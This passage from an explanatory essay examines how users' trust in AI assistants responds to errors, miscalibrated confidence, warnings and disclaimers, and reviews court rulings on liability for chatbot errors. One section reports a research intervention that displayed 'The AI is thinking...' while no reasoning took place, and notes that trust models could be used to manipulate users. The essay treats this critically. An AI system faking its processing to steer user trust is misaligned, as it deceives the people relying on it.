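| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 5.3¢ |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 4.8¢ |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 5.0¢ |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 4.0¢ |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 3.7¢ |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 2.9¢ |

A single confident error by the AI had no statistically significant effect on how much people bet. After five such errors, their bets had not recovered by the end of the game, though people became better at judging when the AI was right.

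Caution was reasonable just after the five errors, because until then every confident answer had been right. It was less reasonable by question 60, when participants had seen several times as many confident answers turn out right as wrong. Low bets also cost them money. To win the most on average, they should have bet the full 10 cents whenever they thought they were more likely right than wrong.

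Distrust also spread to other kinds of question. When the confident errors were all in mathematics or all in trivia, bets fell by 0.94 cents on questions of that kind and by 0.53 cents on the other kind. Some spread is reasonable if the same system produces both kinds of answer, but a user whose assistant gets a date wrong could end up doubting explanations that it handles well.

The original game took under seven minutes on average. Dhuliawala and colleagues point out that people often use real systems in bursts, and that the gaps between them might weaken strong feelings of trust or distrust. The simulated warehouse experiment lasted for days, and people's reliance on an imperfect aid grew over time. Ryser and colleagues call for studies that follow users of language models through repeated use and software updates. Until researchers have followed people for weeks, the slow recovery of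 trust in the betting game is only weak evidence about how long a voter would stay suspicious of her assistant.

### Telling people that the confidence is wrong

Users might react better if someone told them in advance that an assistant's confidence was too high or too low. *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested this with photographs of New York, Chicago and San Francisco. Participants guessed the city, saw an AI's answer and confidence, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time for every group, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

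In the first experiment, 126 people practised on ten photographs without learning the right answers. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI recognised its overconfidence, and 29% of those with the underconfident AI recognised its underconfidence. Most thought the AI's confidence was about right. This isn't surprising without feedback, and even feedback on ten photographs would hardly have been enough to judge the AI's confidence, because an AI that is right 80% of the time gets seven or fewer out of ten right about a third of the time.

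In the second experiment, the researchers told another 126 people whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them feedback during practice. About three-quarters of those with a badly calibrated AI now recognised the problem. The table shows misuse (overreliance), disuse (underreliance) and how much the advice improved people's accuracy.

| AI's confidence | Told about it | Misuse | Disuse | Gain in accuracy, in points |
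|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated | No | 28% | 73% | 11.9 |
| Well calibrated | Yes | 29% | 73% | 12.5 |
| Too high | No | 41% | 73% | 7.2 |
| Too high | Yes | 32% | 80% | 8.0 |
| Too low | No | 30% | 83% | 6.5 |
| Too low | Yes | 32% | 80% | 7.0 |

When people knew that the AI was overconfident, they accepted less wrong advice but also rejected more correct advice, and their accuracy didn't improve significantly. When people knew that the AI was underconfident, they trusted its predictions less than people who hadn't been told, and rejected about as much correct advice. They should have relied on it more, because it was right more often than its stated confidence suggested.

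Participants seem to have treated bad calibration as a sign of general incompetence. They would have done better to read a stated confidence of 80% as 70% and keep using the answers. The researchers' message didn't make that easy, because it gave an example of a miscalibrated AI instead of this AI's actual figures.

### Instructions to be sceptical

A simpler approach is to tell people to be wary. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tried this in four experiments with 131 people in total. Participants sorted abstract shapes into two types or judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated, first alone and then, on a later day, with advice from a supposed AI. The advice was right about 90% of the time at first, then 75%, 60% and 45% of the time in successive blocks, before returning to 90%.

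Before the session with advice, everyone read that the AI was good but could make errors. The researchers also told one group to remain cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on it. The instruction didn't help. That group accepted 44% of the wrong advice and the other group 46%, while both accepted about 85% of the right advice. A more detailed analysis suggests that the group told to be cautious benefited slightly less from right advice, and that the instruction reduced the harm from wrong advice only slightly, if at all.

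The instruction contained no information about which answers were wrong, so it could have helped only by making people examine each picture more carefully. They read it once, at the beginning, and may have stopped thinking about it by the time the advice got worse.

People eventually noticed the decline. Their reported trust changed little after the block with 75% accuracy, fell when the advice got even worse, and didn't recover when the advice improved. Yet they performed as well with the advice at the end as they had at the beginning, which suggests that they were using it about as much. A voter who says she no longer trusts her assistant may still be acting on its answers.

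### Assistants that adapt to the user's trust

An assistant could instead respond to changes in trust as they happen. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) asked laypeople to answer science questions and doctors to diagnose patients, both with advice from a simulated AI. After each of 30 problems, participants learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

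Doctors' trust ratings were closely related to what they did next. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. Some of this may reflect differences between trusting and distrustful doctors rather than changes in an individual doctor's trust.

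In the adaptive version, the AI gave reasons for its answer when a participant's trust was below 5, and reasons the answer might be wrong when trust was above 8. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38%. Always giving the same explanations was less effective, and constant supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate. A forced ten-second pause also reduced overreliance when trust was high. In a test with a real language model, a small version of Llama 3.1, adapting the explanations raised accuracy from 58% to 68% when trust was very low or high and the participant disagreed with the model.

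The method depends on information that an ordinary assistant doesn't have. Participants reported their trust after every problem, and Srinivasan and Thomason couldn't reliably infer from the record of right and wrong answers when that trust was low or high. Participants also learned the correct answer each time, which the voter rarely does.

Another problem is that high trust isn't necessarily too high, as Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge. If an assistant is right 99% of the time on some kind of question, a user who trusts it completely is nearly right to do so. If it gave her reasons for doubt because she trusts it, rather than because the answer is doubtful, its expressions of doubt would be less informative. Srinivasan and Thomason also warn that companies could use a model of a user's trust to manipulate her. One of their own interventions shows how easily this could happen. When trust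 was low, the screen displayed "The AI is thinking..." for ten seconds, although the AI was doing no extra reasoning. The intervention didn't improve people's decisions, and it would fail Baier's test, since anyone who found out about it would have reason to trust the system less.

### When one error should matter a lot

The voter's estimate moved by only half a point because she had checked 200 answers herself. Suppose instead that she has checked none and is relying on a company's claim that the error rate is 5%. She thinks there is a 90% chance that the claim is true and a 10% chance that the real rate is 30%, so she expects 7.5% of answers to be wrong. Then the first answer she checks is wrong.

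An error is six times as likely if the rate is 30% as if it is 5%. One error therefore lowers the odds that the company's figure is true from 9:1 to 9:6, or from 90% to 60%, and doubles the error rate she should expect to 15%. If the next answer she checks is also wrong, the chance that the figure is true falls to 20%, and she should expect a quarter of the answers to be wrong. She is right to lose a lot of trust, because the errors are evidence against the claim she based it on.

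An error should also lower a user's trust in an assistant's stated confidence, and more so when that confidence was high. Suppose she is 95% sure that when an assistant claims 99% confidence, it is right 99% of the time, and the only alternative she considers is that such answers are right 70% of the time. A wrong answer is 30 times as likely under the alternative, so after seeing one she should be only 39% sure that the stated confidence is accurate. She would have learned almost nothing from an error in an answer given with 60% confidence, since four in ten such answers should be wrong even if the stated confidence is accurate.

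If an assistant's answers given with "99% confidence" are really right 70% of the time, a user no longer has a reason to believe the stated confidence. The answers may still be better than her own guesses, so she should check them instead of ignoring them. A single error can disprove a claim only if the claim rules out errors. For example, if a company says that its assistant copies all deadlines from an official database and can't alter them, one deadline that differs from the database shows that the claim is false.

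## What a standing warning does, and who answers for errors

Many assistants display a standing warning, a fixed notice that they can make mistakes. No error can disprove it, and it is equally true of an assistant that is wrong once in ten answers and one that is wrong once in ten thousand. It includes no error rate and no list of the kinds of question the assistant handles badly. Because it is the same for right and wrong answers, it doesn't help users judge which answers are more likely to be right.

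The survey by Ryser and colleagues suggests that most users already know that AI assistants can make mistakes. A standing warning can still remind them to check. But if the voter should check any answer with more than a 2.8% chance of being wrong, the warning doesn't help her identify those answers.

### Whether a warning changes reliance

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested a warning on 400 Americans. Participants answered two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They answered alone first, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. About half of the advice on the logic questions was wrong.

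One group saw ordinary advice. A second group saw the same advice followed by a reminder to verify it, because the assistant "may not have complete information about your context". A third saw the model's least probable words highlighted in red, and a fourth saw reasoning that pointed to an answer without stating it. The table covers the logic questions where the advice differed from a participant's first answer.

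| Form of the advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% |
| With a warning | 71% | 44% |
| With highlighted words | 52% | 38% |
| With the answer left implicit | 58% | 37% |

All three changes made people follow wrong advice less often, but only the warning did so without also making them follow right advice less often. With the warning, the ratio of right advice followed to wrong advice followed rose from 1.17 to 1.62, which was statistically significant (p = 0.04), though neither rate changed significantly by itself. The researchers made 36 such comparisons, and about two would reach significance by chance if nothing had any effect.

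The warning didn't significantly improve people's final answers. One reason is that Bo and colleagues also counted swapping one wrong answer for another as overreliance, and such swaps don't change accuracy. If the warning affected people equally whether their first answer was right or wrong, the changes in the table would raise accuracy by only about four percentage points. An experiment with about 200 answers per group could easily miss an increase that small.

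With the warning, people fully adopted 21% of the bad advice on the jars instead of 32%, and 39% of the good advice instead of 47%, though only the first difference was significant. If both differences are real, the warning looks reasonable when half of the advice is bad. In 1,000 answers from an assistant that gives good advice 95% of the time, the same warning would stop a user from fully adopting 5 or 6 bad answers and 76 good ones.

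The researchers had asked participants not to look anything up, so the most a reminder to verify could do was make them think harder. The warning might do more for a voter who can open the state's election website. But participants saw it only four times, and Bo and colleagues expect that people would learn to ignore it with longer use, as they do with alarms that are usually false. If an assistant is right 95% of the time, 19 of every 20 warnings come with a right answer. One remedy they mention is to show the warning only where error rates are particularly high, but it would then no longer be a standing warning.

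A concrete example of an error may have more effect than a general notice. Some participants in the survey by Ryser and colleagues apparently first learned about hallucinations from an example in the questionnaire. One wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure", which is an overreaction if most of those answers were right. Of all the users surveyed, 49% said hallucinations had not changed their trust, and 31% reported a significant loss of trust.

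### Disclaimers inside answers

A model can also put a disclaimer in the answer itself, such as a statement that it is not a doctor. For *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked 17 language models 500 common medical questions, three times each. Such disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2022. The average was 12.4% for models from 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

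Advice to see a doctor didn't count as a disclaimer, so these figures may understate how cautious the newer models were. The researchers also used the developer interface, where they wouldn't have seen a notice that an app displays on its own screen.

They report a similar fall in disclaimers on answers about medical images, from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but the second figure doesn't fit their results for individual models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash still added disclaimers to 27% of its answers about mammograms, 69% of those about chest X-rays and 26% of those about skin. Averaging the four models from 2025 gives about 10%.

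Sharma and colleagues consider the decline in disclaimers dangerous and want one in every medical answer, adapted to how serious the question is. The adaptation matters more, because a disclaimer in every answer would have the same weakness as a standing warning. The old disclaimers weren't well matched to the danger of the question. GPT-3.5 Turbo added one to 81% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions, where a mistake can be very harmful. The study didn't test whether disclaimers change what patients do.

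### How often users question an answer

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* estimated how often people question assistants in real conversations, using a language model to classify 368,644 replies to answers that contained a checkable claim or recommendation. In 28.7% of the replies, the user asked for support ("Are you sure?") or disputed the answer. These replies were concentrated in certain conversations, and in the most sceptical tenth of the longer ones, users questioned at least 70% of the answers.

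The 28.7% covers only people who wrote back, so it leaves out a voter who reads a date and closes the window, as well as anyone who looked the answer up elsewhere. The people in the sample had also shared their conversations publicly or agreed to their collection, so they may not be typical users.

Users questioned answers with disclaimers more often than similar answers without them. The ratio of requests for support to acceptances was 47% higher, and the ratio of disputes to acceptances was 67% higher. Assistants may add disclaimers to answers that users would have doubted anyway, so this doesn't show that disclaimers cause scrutiny. The disclaimers also appeared on only some answers, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of a notice that never changes.

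Someone who follows a warning's advice to check an answer also needs something to check it against. About 32% of the answers seemed to appeal to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. Some assistants may have displayed links that the saved conversations didn't preserve.

A person who checks some AI answers may accept others unchecked, so two survey findings that seem to disagree can both be true. Nearly all the users surveyed by Warren and colleagues said they checked at least sometimes, while Ryser and colleagues cite a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy.

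Asking the assistant about a doubtful answer offers little protection. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted plausible errors in a model's replies while 77 people solved quizzes, summarised an article and planned a trip. Some of the people who let many errors into their final work had hesitated and asked the model follow-up questions, then accepted the false information anyway. People who let few errors through tended to read the task carefully first and to work more independently once they had verified a reply.

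### Whether a warning withdraws a commitment

A standing warning also affects what a company can be held to. On Hawley's account, the voter can trust a company to provide accurate answers only if she believes it has committed to doing so. A company that tells users its assistant makes mistakes has declined to make that commitment for any particular answer. The voter can still rely on the date, but if it is wrong, she can't say the company broke its word.

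One objection is that a company can commit itself in other ways. If it advertises its assistant as a good way to prepare for an election, it invites people to rely on the answers, and a warning in small print doesn't obviously undo that. A restaurant that advertises a nut-free menu can't escape blame by printing on the receipt that any dish may contain nuts.

Others see the warning as a reason to trust the company more. A company is more trustworthy if it promises only what it can deliver, and no current assistant can guarantee that every answer is right. When the American radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI over a false answer from ChatGPT, OpenAI told the court that it had been "consistently open about the limitations" of its technology.

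This view is right about the guarantee and compatible with Hawley's account. A company can refuse to promise that each answer is correct and still commit to testing the assistant carefully, fixing the errors it finds and reporting the results truthfully. But a standing warning gives users very little information. If a company knows that its assistant gets one in seven voting questions wrong, and says only that the assistant can make mistakes, it withholds the figure that would help a voter decide whether to check.

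OpenAI also used its warnings to deny that it had made a commitment. According to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI*, the company cited them in arguing that ChatGPT's outputs shouldn't count as statements of fact, and suggested that "probabilistic" outputs never really could. This argument is hard to reconcile with measuring an error rate, because an answer can be wrong only if it states something. It also fits poorly with ordinary uses of ChatGPT, such as a voter asking for a date.

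### Evidence about the company

If the voter's trust depends partly on the company, she needs evidence about the company too. In *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) argue that users trust both an assistant and its developer, and that this trust is justified only with good evidence of competence and alignment. Alignment here means that the interests and values of the assistant, developer and user don't conflict in ways that harm the user.

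An error rate is evidence of the assistant's competence. It doesn't show whether the developer would publish a bad result or remove useful hedges because they put users off.

Manzini and colleagues therefore want evidence from three levels: the assistant's design, the developer's practices and outside governance. For the voter, the first could be a link to the official deadline, the second a record of publishing even embarrassing test results, and the third a test like the one a nonprofit commissioned before the 2026 midterms. Manzini and colleagues all worked at Google, which makes one of the assistants in question, but their argument would subject Google to more scrutiny.

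A voter has no time to study a company's practices, so she has to trust the testers instead. That is still an improvement if the testers don't profit from her using the assistant. Manzini and colleagues also describe a view on which people shouldn't need to trust an organisation whose motives they can't judge. A patient who knows nothing about a hospital's doctors can still have confidence in her treatment, because professional rules, certification and the law constrain the doctors. Legal liability could give users of assistants a similar assurance, but only if a warning alone doesn't remove the liability.

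### Two rulings

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket being issued, even if they had already travelled. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied after travelling, but the airline refused because its policy didn't allow that. The chatbot's reply had linked to a page with the correct rule.

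In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it carelessly gave misleading information, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot said. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, called the argument "a remarkable submission", and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

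The tribunal also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a company's website against another. This also makes economic sense. If 1,000 customers ask about the same rule and each spends $5 worth of time checking the answer, that is $5,000 worth of time spent guarding against an error that the airline could correct once.

*Moffatt* doesn't settle what effect a warning can have, because the decision mentions no warning on the chatbot. Air Canada did rely on the terms of its contract, but that defence failed for lack of proof because the airline never gave the tribunal the text.

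Warnings were central to Walters's defamation case against OpenAI. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit, and ChatGPT falsely stated that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI on May 19, 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) describes the case as apparently the first lawsuit to claim that a chatbot had defamed someone.

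Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, lists three independent grounds for the decision: a reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the output as stating actual facts, Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he couldn't claim damages. He would therefore have lost even if ChatGPT had displayed no warnings.

Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT knowing that it would make things up. Goldman, a law professor, reports in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that the court replied that this would make a developer liable for every error, however careful the developer had been. A known error rate above zero is therefore not negligence in itself. Walters could have tried to show that OpenAI took less care than a reasonable publisher would, but he offered no evidence of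 what such a publisher would do. Goldman points out that a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the industry's standard of care, so it will probably always meet that standard.

The ruling only weakly supports the idea that a standing warning alone protects a company. Riehl had seen ChatGPT invent things before, and he established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. According to AEI, an American think tank, ChatGPT had also told him that it couldn't open the link to the complaint and had no information about the period when it was filed. Those warnings were about this answer specifically, so they gave him a much better reason for doubt than a standing warning could.

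The two decisions don't conflict, because Moffatt believed a chatbot and lost money, while Riehl didn't believe one and nobody lost anything. Neither case involved someone who, like a voter who misses her deadline, had seen a general warning, relied on a wrong answer anyway and suffered for it.

Users can also be answerable to others for errors they pass on. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* describes *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in which a federal court in New York sanctioned lawyers who had submitted court decisions that an AI system had invented.

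### Later decisions

In June 2026, a Munich court treated Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results, as Google's own words and held the company liable for false claims in them (Stanciuc, *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules*, 2026). The summaries had wrongly linked two publishers to scams (So, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*, 2026). Google said it would appeal (Tech Times, *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable*, 2026).

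In July 2026, Google also failed to end an American defamation suit by the activist Robby Starbuck, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The case can continue, but the decision doesn't establish that Google is liable.

Tedone doubts that courts will keep giving warnings so much weight as assistants become more accurate and people trust them more. If an assistant is wrong half the time and warns users of this, a user who acts on its answers without checking is mostly to blame. If it is right 99% of the time, relying on it is often reasonable even for someone who has read the warning, because checking would take more effort than it is worth. Greater accuracy would leave companies with fewer errors to answer for, but make it harder to blame users for believing the errors that remain.
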